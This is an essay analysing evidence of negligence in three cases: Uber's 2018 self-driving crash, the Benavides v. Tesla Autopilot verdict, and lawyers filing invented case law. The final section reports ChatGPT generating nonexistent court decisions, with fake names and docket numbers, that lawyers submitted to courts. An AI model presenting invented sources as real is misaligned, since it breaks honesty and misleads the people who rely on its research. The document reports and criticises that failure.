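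The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case. It can legally compel companies to produce evidence, though nothing in its published account suggests that it needed to. Uber and Volvo took part as formal parties and supplied sensor logs, cabin video, staff records and simulations. Investigators checked Uber's record of the car's movements against data from Volvo's modules. The NTSB published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and a public docket of supporting reports. The agency does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

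### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. At 44 mph the car could have stopped in less than a third of that distance. But the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and it kept changing her classification:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
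| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but after each change the software treated her as an object with no history of movement.

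Uber had also made no provision for jaywalkers. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, although it could still predict their path from their movement if it classified them consistently. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reported that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. A loosely worded sentence in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the docket, can be read that way, but the final report describes the narrower fault of not assigning that goal, which is still serious.

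The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, so that it could check whether the hazard was real or the operator could take over. The company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator received no alert during that second. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to lessen the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

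Removing the one-second pause would not have been enough, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. Under that limit, the car would lose ½ × 5 × *t*² metres per second of speed in *t* seconds. Braking immediately, with 1.2 seconds available, would therefore have slowed it by 3.6 metres per second (about 8 mph), from 43 mph to about 35.

### The NTSB's explanation

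The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Cabin video showed her looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's logs are inconsistent with this.

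The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. The contributing factors at Uber were poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed two other contributing factors, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

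"Inadequate safety culture" is too vague to identify a skipped practice, though it may describe the company fairly. Two engineers could read it and build entirely different things. The NTSB recommended a formal safety management system, which is more definite, and Uber expected to take four or five years to complete it. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives April 2024 as the date the agency closed that recommendation, by which time another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit. Uber founded the unit only in 2015, so it is hard to say how much of such a system the unit should have had by 2018. According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the unit had a technical system-safety team but no formal safety plan and no manager for operational safety.

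Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalysed the public investigation reports and sorted the sources of risk into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew) and cultural. The grouping helps anyone redesigning a test programme, since better software alone would have left the operators unsupervised. It is less useful for deciding blame, because a researcher who starts from a fatal crash and looks for organisational and cultural weaknesses will find some, and would probably find similar ones at companies whose cars had not hit anyone.

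### Which precautions pass the tests

Uber's critics have named several specific precautions, and the evidence for them differs a good deal. The table uses the five grades of evidence.

| Precaution | Documentation | Affordability | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second operator in the car | Shown | Shown | Supported |
| Regular review of cabin video | Shown | Supported | Unknown |
| Volvo's emergency braking left on | Shown | Unknown | Supported |
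| Software that allowed for jaywalkers | Shown | Unknown | Supported |

The risk of distracted operators passes the documentation test because Uber had recorded it before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company reviewed cabin video and found that 18 operators had broken its phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Managers seldom checked the videos, and usually only after someone reported a problem, so there may have been many more violations. Decades of research had also found that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when the failures are rare. In a 2017 report, the NTSB had blamed driver inattention for a fatal Tesla crash.

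Uber also knew about jaywalkers. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. By the time of the crash, the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The fleet's earlier crashes are much weaker evidence. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about eighteen months. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent post. In the other, it hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. It is not obvious that any precaution against those accidents would have saved Herzberg.

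Using a second operator is the strongest candidate for a practice that Uber skipped. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to make the recording easier, which allowed it to run more cars. Its earlier use of two operators shows that it could afford the second. Fortune (2019) reports that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two.

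The NTSB said that phasing out the second operator removed a layer of protection, but it did not say that a second operator would have saved Herzberg. A colleague working on a laptop might have missed her too. Still, few employees would stream a television show for a whole trip beside a colleague whom the company encouraged to report violations, and a driver who was watching the road would probably have had time to stop. A colleague's presence may not have reliably deterred phone use, however. Uber's 18 phone violations come from a period that began about six months before it phased out the second operator, so some of those drivers may have had a colleague next to them.

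Regular video checks would have cost little because the cars already had cameras. They meet the detection test for distraction in general, since the cameras had caught other operators, but they may not meet it for this operator. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash, and they did not establish whether she had watched shows on earlier shifts. If she had not, reviewing old footage would have revealed nothing, although the prospect of a review might have deterred her.

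The most striking evidence against Uber concerns the Volvo's factory-fitted braking system, which could detect pedestrians and brake for them. Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo simulated what the system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 variations, the simulated car missed her because it slowed down enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

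Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 44 mph, and the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian only at speeds up to 43 mph. But an independent test supports the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove the same model of car at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

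It is harder to say whether Uber could reasonably have left the system on. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber had solved both problems by December 2018, nine months after the crash, by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking commands took priority. It did so while public testing was stopped and the whole company was focused on safety. The NTSB did not say how much work the fix took, or whether Uber had considered it earlier. Uber could also have made up for the lost protection by driving more slowly or by keeping the second operator, the precaution with the best evidence.

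Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of its software. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, which would have prevented the crash. By then, the engineers had worked on the software for another six months and knew exactly which failure mattered. The NTSB noted that Uber had planned some changes before the crash, but did not specify which ones. Keeping an object's earlier positions after a reclassification may have been harder than it sounds, because it had to work reliably in city traffic.

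### The manager's email

Efrati reported in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (The Information) that Robbie Miller, a manager in test operations, emailed a warning to the top executives of Uber's self-driving unit five days before the crash. Miller wrote that the software was dangerous and that operators lacked proper training and kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. Fortune (2018) reported that lawyers also received the email and that current and former employees confirmed the account. Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018).

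The email would be strong evidence on the internal-signal test. But press reports are the source for it, and the NTSB's final report does not mention it, so its existence and content count as supported rather than shown.

MyJoyOnline quotes Miller as writing that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February", which would mean about 14 cases that month. That fits poorly with Uber's figure of 37 incidents in eighteen months. The two counts may cover different things, since Uber's includes only cars in autonomous mode and Miller also blamed the operators' behaviour.

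Uber could not have hired and trained hundreds of people in five days. It could have stopped driving while it looked into the complaint, as it stopped the day after the crash, though few companies stop a whole fleet over one email. But Miller had complained before. Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018) mentions a near miss he reported in November 2017, and The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* reports his complaint that the unit had "essentially ignored" an incident on a Pittsburgh sidewalk for days.

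The 18 phone violations are a better-documented warning than Miller's email. Uber dealt with each offender but did not start regular checks, and during the same months it took the second person out of the cars. That response would have been inadequate even without the email.

### The case for blaming only the operator

The operator had three weeks of training and knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel, but she broke the rule throughout the trip. An employer that has trained its staff and forbidden something dangerous can reasonably expect them to comply, and the NTSB named her conduct as the probable cause.

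Arizona prosecutors took a similar view. They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received probation. They did not charge Uber. Phillip Morgan, a lawyer writing for the University of York, noted that the end of the criminal case did not free Uber from other kinds of liability. But Uber settled early with Herzberg's family (Streetsblog USA, 2019), so no civil court decided whether the company had taken reasonable care.

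The operator's guilt does not clear Uber, because two parties can each skip a precaution that would have prevented the same death. Uber's whole plan for emergencies relied on an attentive operator at the wheel, and it knew from its own files that some operators were on their phones. An employer that knows this has to plan for operators breaking the rule against phone use.

A more serious objection is that paying attention might not have helped. Visual Expert, a site on human factors in accidents, argues that some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg, so prosecutors should not have charged Vasquez. The NTSB disagreed. It calculated that a driver leaving the bend 243 feet before the crash site could have stopped by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. That estimate looks cautious. At the braking force police measured there, the car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, which leaves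 roughly 2.7 seconds to react. On the other hand, the officer who could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there.

If Visual Expert is right, a second operator and better supervision would have been less likely to save Herzberg, since their main benefit was to keep the driver's eyes on the road. The case against Uber would then rest more on its decision to turn off Volvo's automatic braking, which did not depend on anyone paying attention.

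### What an outsider could conclude at each date

| Date | Newly public evidence | Verdict on Uber the evidence could support |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Crash footage; earlier troubles in the test programme | None |
| May 2018 | Volvo's emergency braking was off | Unproven: cost and effect unknown |
| June 2018 | The operator was watching television | Unproven: quality of supervision unknown |
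| December 2018 | Miller's email | Unproven, but an ignored warning is likely |
| November 2019 | NTSB docket and final report | Skipped practice supported for the second operator |

In the first week, people could easily have judged the crash either unavoidable or preventable, on equally poor evidence. In the footage that police released, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, so the crash looks unavoidable. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found it much better lit than the video suggests. Fortune (2018) listed the programme's earlier troubles six days after the crash, including frequent takeovers by operators, a car that had flipped on its side in Arizona and a collision in Pittsburgh a few days earlier. Police had found Uber not at fault in Arizona, fault in Pittsburgh was still undecided, and neither incident showed a precaution that would have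 protected a pedestrian.

After the NTSB's preliminary report in May, critics could name a specific precaution, leaving Volvo's braking system on. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) said Uber had disabled that system to avoid "erratic vehicle behavior". But according to the final report, Uber limited its own software's braking because of false alarms, and switched off Volvo's system for a different reason, radar and brake conflicts. Anyone judging in May whether Uber could have left Volvo's system on would therefore have considered the wrong obstacle.

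By November 2019 the evidence was good enough for a verdict, but some people claimed more than it supported. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and that only its exact time and place could not have been foreseen. As evidence, he cited figures on pedestrian deaths in the dark and away from junctions. They came from an NTSB study published in September 2018, six months after Herzberg died. The risk was familiar long before then, but Uber could not have read that study before the crash, although it did have records of 18 operators it had caught using their phones.

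## Tesla Autopilot on trial: evidence obtained through a lawsuit

Tesla's Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that steered the car within its lane and controlled its speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla using it ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, and the case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, reached a jury in 2025. Much of the public evidence exists because the plaintiffs could demand documents from the company and question its witnesses under oath.

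### The crash and the verdict

George McGee was driving home from Boca Raton, about 100 miles away, in a 2019 Model S he had owned for three months. Autopilot limited itself to 45 mph on this road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple.

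The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out what both sides agreed on before the trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He knew the car would not stop at stop signs, though he testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car.

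McGee settled with the plaintiffs separately (Fortune (2025)). Judge Beth Bloom threw out two of the four claims against Tesla and left the jury to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla's warnings were inadequate. On 1 August 2025, after about seven hours of deliberation, the jury found Tesla liable. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, holding McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reported. Tesla's share came to $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

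Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) that Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, and that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the appeals court to void the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages.

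The smaller request concerns a cap that limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Tesla applies the cap to its own share of the compensatory damages, which would cut the total it owes to about $170 million. The plaintiffs apply it to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would leave the award intact (Michigan Public (2025)). Tesla has meanwhile settled a series of other cases and retired the Autopilot name (Marquette University Law School, *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026)).

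### What Tesla knew by April 2019

This case easily meets the documentation test. The NTSB had investigated the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a truck crossing a Florida highway in 2016 while on Autopilot. In 2017 it recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla judged attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which the NTSB called a "poor surrogate." The agency sent its recommendations to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not reply.

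Tesla argues that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, later rejected the recommendations. But the letter Tesla cites dates from June 2020, so the company could not have relied on it in 2019. NHTSA's own conclusion that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive is likewise weak evidence against Tesla, because it came five years after the crash.

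At least two more drivers had died using Autopilot by then. Walter Huang hit a concrete barrier on a California highway in 2018 while playing a game on his phone, and Jeremy Banner hit a truck crossing his path in Florida in March 2019. Whether these deaths count as the same failure depends on which precaution is being considered. Better monitoring might have saved Huang, but a rule confining Autopilot to highways would not have, because he was on one. The deaths of Brown and Banner are better precedents for that rule because cross traffic was the danger in both.

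Bloom faced a similar problem in deciding which earlier crashes the jury could hear about. Tesla had admitted knowing of eight in which an inattentive driver was using Autopilot's steering. She allowed them as evidence of what Tesla knew, but told jurors not to infer that a defect had caused those crashes or that their circumstances were similar to those in this case.

The best evidence of foresight comes from Tesla itself. According to a company document that Tesla (2025) quotes in its post-trial motion, its engineers had considered while developing Autopilot that drivers might stop paying attention or use it on unsuitable roads. Tesla cites the document to show that it took these risks seriously, but in doing so it also admits that it foresaw them.

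Tesla also had an internal signal, at least in McGee's case. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout," which switched Autopilot off for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. He usually got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive. The average interruption was two and a half minutes. This is strong evidence that the lockout did not work on him. Judging how dangerous the pattern was would also require knowing how many owners had as many strikeouts and never crashed, and neither the court's order nor Tesla's motion gives that number.

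### What Tesla could have done

The plaintiffs proposed several precautions, and the case for each is different.

The first was to make Autopilot unavailable on unsuitable roads. The owner's manual said that its steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, and Card Sound Road is a two-lane country road with curves, pedestrians and cross traffic. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have enforced the limit in 2019. The car already identified the class of road it was on and lowered its maximum speed accordingly. Tesla also already blocked the steering feature in other situations, such as when the driver's seat belt was unfastened.

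Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said that other carmakers, including General Motors and Ford, were already restricting their driver-assistance systems to certain roads (Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025)). Tesla replied that of the more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only GM's Cadillac CT6 had such a restriction. Tesla's count looks right, since Ford's system did not go on sale until 2021.

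One company's example can be enough, as it was when only one tug line supplied radios. But the Cadillac is a weaker precedent because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which gave GM a stronger reason to restrict the roads where its system would work. Industry guidance also left it to drivers to decide where to use systems like Autopilot.

Tesla's better argument is that Autopilot makes driving safer, so a restriction would have removed a safety feature from many roads and deprived Tesla of data for improving it. If Autopilot did prevent more crashes than it caused on country roads, restricting it there would have been a serious drawback. But Tesla's motion contains no figures for such roads. Tesla also told owners in the manual not to use the steering feature there, so it can hardly count the loss of that use as a large burden.

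The second precaution was a longer lockout. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, testified that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would probably have prevented the crash. Tesla could have done this by changing a penalty it had introduced in 2016, without adding a sensor. It has since adopted such a policy, which shows that a suspension was feasible. Before the crash, no one appears to have proposed a suspension of exactly one week, but drivers could cancel the existing lockout by stopping for a moment, an obvious weakness that Tesla could have seen in its logs.

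The third was a camera aimed at the driver's face. By Tesla's count, four car models had one in 2019, so the technology was on the market. Using it would have required suitable hardware in every car, and the court papers do not include its cost.

The last was for the car to warn McGee or brake for the Tahoe. Tesla had a good defence on this point. Its expert tested three 2019 cars from Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo, and Tesla says that none of the leading models could have avoided the crash. Their emergency braking was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, partly because a car that reacts to everything beside the road will brake when there is no hazard. The plaintiffs objected that the test drivers had left the cars' driver-assistance systems off. But they never named a car that would have stopped, and Moore did not claim that the Tesla's emergency braking should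 have triggered.

Tesla opens its motion by arguing that no vehicle in the world could have prevented the crash. That answers the complaint about braking but not the one about roads. A road restriction works by preventing Autopilot from being switched on, so it doesn't matter whether any car could have stopped in time. Tesla also argued that no car of 2019 combined all the features the plaintiffs wanted, but the plaintiffs needed only one feature that would have prevented the death.

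### Whether McGee would have crashed anyway

Causation is the weakest part of the case against Tesla. People drop phones in ordinary cars too, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone if he had been steering the car himself. Tesla stresses that his foot was on the accelerator and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds.

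The evidence that the driver's hands were on the wheel helps Tesla less than it seems to. It shows that he passed the car's attention check while feeling around on the floor, which is the fault the NTSB had described. It also weakens the case for the one-week suspension, because a driver could avoid strikeouts by keeping a hand on the wheel while looking at his phone.

The best argument that Autopilot mattered is that it was steering, which removed the pressure on McGee to keep his eyes on the road. At 62 mph, or 91 feet a second, the junction was visible for about 11 seconds. A driver steering by hand on a narrow road can't look away for long without drifting, and one glance up would have shown McGee where he was.

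Like a road restriction, a one-week suspension would probably have left the driver without Autopilot at the junction. He averaged about one strikeout per commute, so unless he changed his habits, he would have spent most weeks suspended, and the strikeout earlier on the final drive would have started another suspension.

An alarm might also have worked, but no car was capable of sounding one. The Tesla registered the stop sign from about 200 feet away, and the Tahoe stood nearly 140 feet beyond the sign, according to a reconstruction by Tesla's experts. A car braking hard from 62 mph on a dry road needs about 160 feet to stop, so McGee would have had about two seconds to sit up and react before he had to brake.

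| Precaution | Affordability | Causation | Verdict on Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Supported | Supported, narrowly | Skipped practice supported |
| One-week suspension after a strikeout | Supported | Supported, narrowly | Skipped practice supported, less firmly |
| Camera watching the driver | Unknown | Unknown | Unproven |
| Alarm or braking for the Tahoe | Contradicted | Supported | No adequate fix |

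McGee's conduct would have been reckless in any car, and none of this excuses it. But the NTSB had warned about this kind of misuse and Tesla's engineers had considered it, so Tesla had reason to take precautions.

### The crash data

Computer records show what the car detected, when it warned McGee and how often he had misused Autopilot. Tesla had said it lacked some of the crash data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it. Cummings and Moore relied on the car's logs and on a video marked up with the objects its computer had detected. Without such records, the main evidence about the last seconds would have been McGee's memory, and he was looking at the floor at the time.

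Both sides could use the records, since they also showed the driver's pressure on the accelerator and hands on the wheel. The plaintiffs nevertheless accused Tesla of a cover-up. According to Tesla's motion, Bloom had rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and had found no harm to the plaintiffs' case. She still let the jury hear about the dispute, and three witnesses testified only about that.

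If the plaintiffs had believed Tesla when it said it had no relevant data, they would have lost the evidence, whether or not Tesla's mistake was honest. They could check because they had money for an expert and because part of the evidence was in the car. A person harmed by a chatbot usually has no such object to examine, because the records are on the company's servers. An outsider should therefore grade a company's statement that it has no relevant data as "alleged" at best.

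### What the jury decided

The jury could award compensatory damages without finding that Tesla was careless, because both surviving claims were for strict product liability. The plaintiffs had to show it was more likely than not that a defect in the design or the warnings helped cause the injuries. Under Florida law, they could prove a design defect by showing that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without proving that a better design was available. The $42.6 million award therefore does not show whether the affordability test was met.

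The punitive award comes closer to a finding that Tesla skipped a practice. It required proof of intentional misconduct or gross negligence by a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence. The jury instructions, quoted by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), defined gross negligence as conduct reckless enough to amount to "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives or safety. If the jury applied the instructions properly, it must have believed that Tesla understood the danger.

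It is less certain that this jury applied it properly. Late in the trial, Bloom ruled that the missing data had no bearing on punitive damages, but the plaintiffs' lawyers still told jurors in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt." Cummings told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was guessing at the jurors' reasons, but if she was right, part of the $200 million punishes Tesla for what it did after the crash.

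The jury did not say which of the plaintiffs' theories it accepted, so the verdict also does not show which precaution Tesla should have taken. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that jurors blamed the technology for letting McGee look away and then for failing to warn him that the road was ending. Better limits on Autopilot might have kept him from looking away, but jurors also faulted Tesla for lacking a warning that, on the evidence at trial, no car had.

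The 33% measures Tesla's share of responsibility, not how confident the jurors were. Rane writes that the jury found Tesla's attempt to blame the driver unconvincing, but the jury assigned the driver twice as much responsibility as Tesla. Bloom's later ruling adds less support for the verdict than the headlines suggest, because a judge can uphold a verdict without agreeing with it, as long as a reasonable jury could have reached it. Another jury could hear similar evidence about another crash and find for Tesla.

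Bloom admitted the NTSB's factual accident reports but excluded its conclusions, according to the legal database Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Anyone judging Tesla from the public record can use both, so in this respect they have better evidence than the jury did.

### A case Tesla won

Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, but the driver in that crash had been drinking. The lawsuit over Jeremy Banner's death is a closer comparison. The plaintiff made nearly the same complaints: Tesla should have confined Autopilot to highways without cross traffic, monitored drivers with a camera, and advertised and warned more honestly. A Florida appeals court ruled in 2025 that the plaintiff could not seek punitive damages. It held that Autopilot was state of the art, met all industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings. The court did not decide whether the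 design was defective.

Bloom distinguished the two cases by their evidence. She wrote that the record in Banner's case appeared to contain no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had been able to avoid it, or that Tesla could have fixed it. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had evidence on all three points, including the Cadillac and the admission by Tesla's expert. The documentation and affordability tests cover largely the same points.

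Tesla disputes the distinction, saying that the Banner plaintiff had also gathered evidence, including that Tesla knew of a similar earlier accident, and that Bloom later excluded much of what had set *Benavides* apart. Tesla may be right that the appeals court will see little difference. But the NTSB had issued its recommendations and GM was selling its Cadillac before either crash. If Bloom described the Banner file correctly, the two plaintiffs had presented different evidence, and Tesla's victory in *Banner* is poor evidence that it had no affordable precaution to take.

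## Invented court citations: how the same mistake became inexcusable

A government agency spent twenty months gathering the evidence about Uber, and much of the evidence about Tesla came out only through a lawsuit. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent court decision is far easier to judge, because anyone can search for the decision and fail to find it. Lawyers have been filing such citations since early 2023, usually after asking a chatbot for legal research and copying its answer. The error, called a hallucination, and the precaution against it are much the same each time. But lawyers now have far more reason to expect the error than they did in 2023, so these cases show how the documentation test depends on the date.

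### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, but his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT. He had never used it before and thought it was "like a super search engine", according to the judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023).

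Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue his position, then to supply supporting cases, and then to supply more. ChatGPT generated excerpts from decisions with plausible names, judges and docket numbers, but at least six of the decisions were invented. Schwartz put them in a court filing. His colleague Peter LoDuca checked the style and grammar and signed the filing on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases.

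Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine. Schwartz assembled excerpts of eight, LoDuca swore to them without asking any questions, and neither mentioned ChatGPT until 25 May. Schwartz later testified, "I just never thought it could be made up," but he also admitted that he had looked for one of the cases, *Varghese*, and not found it. It is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before the first filing or only before the second.

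Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of an opinion. He gave weight to their remorse, their clean records and the heavy publicity.

The ruling depends heavily on what the lawyers did after Avianca challenged them, though people often cite it as proof that courts punish lawyers for failing to check a chatbot's work. Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, precedent allowed him to impose them only if he found bad faith. He wrote that sloppy research alone would only have been unreasonable. He found bad faith in Schwartz's silence about the missing case and his misleading accounts of how he had used ChatGPT. He found it in LoDuca's lie about a vacation to gain time, but also in LoDuca's signing the first filing without checking anything. Castel wrote that the record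 "would look quite different" if the two had confessed promptly.

### What a lawyer could have known in March 2023

Few lawyers knew in March 2023 that a chatbot could invent an entire court decision. The best-known warnings came later, many of them because of *Mata*, so they don't show what Schwartz should have known when he wrote the filing. OpenAI did warn on ChatGPT's opening screen that the chatbot might occasionally generate incorrect information. A first-time user should have read that, but could easily have taken it to mean ordinary mistakes.

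The duty to check citations is much older than chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. Reading each cited decision keeps a lawyer from relying on an invented case or on a real case that doesn't support the argument. Because one precaution prevents both errors, they count as the same failure mode, which was already well documented in March 2023. Schwartz's ignorance of chatbots made his first mistake easier to forgive, but he still had a duty to look up his cases.

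The ignorance also lasted only two weeks, until Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find the decisions. That gave Schwartz and LoDuca a specific warning about their own filing, which very clearly meets the internal-signal test.

### The warnings accumulate

Judges began to act before Castel ruled. By the end of May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, was requiring every lawyer in his court to certify that a human had checked any AI-drafted text. He explained that chatbots "make stuff up—even quotes and citations" (Above the Law, 2023). In June a magistrate judge in Illinois ordered lawyers to disclose their use of AI, and said he would treat a lawyer's signature as a statement that the lawyer had read the cases cited (Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls with Standing Orders* (2023)).

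In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the main national body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. It advised lawyers to understand the limits of the AI tools they use and to review AI output, including citations, before submitting it to a court. The opinion is not binding, but after it was issued, US lawyers could hardly claim that the profession had given no guidance.

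English lawyers had also been warned by then. In *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) listed guidance that the barristers' regulator, the solicitors' regulator, the judiciary and the Bar Council had issued between October 2023 and January 2024. The High Court described the risks of using AI for legal research as "now well known", said that guidance alone had proved insufficient, and asked the professional bodies to do more.

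The judgment covered two cases. In one, a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions in a homeless man's claim for housing. In the other, an £89.4 million dispute with a Qatari bank, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to nonexistent cases, and one of the fakes bore the name of the judge hearing the application.

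Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of such cases. MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on hallucinated material. He makes some exceptions for decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

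The total therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, but it includes many people who had no lawyer. In February 2026 the database held only 239 American cases in which a lawyer was responsible. The growth also doesn't show that chatbots invent cases more often than they used to, since far more people use them and judges now know what to look for. But the list is good evidence that the error is well documented, because a lawyer who files an invented case in late 2026 is repeating a mistake that courts have described publicly about two thousand times.

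In a post on *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalled expecting in 2023 that the publicity about *Mata* would keep lawyers from making the same mistake, and called that assumption naive. Wide publicity establishes that a professional should have known about a risk, even if not every professional did.

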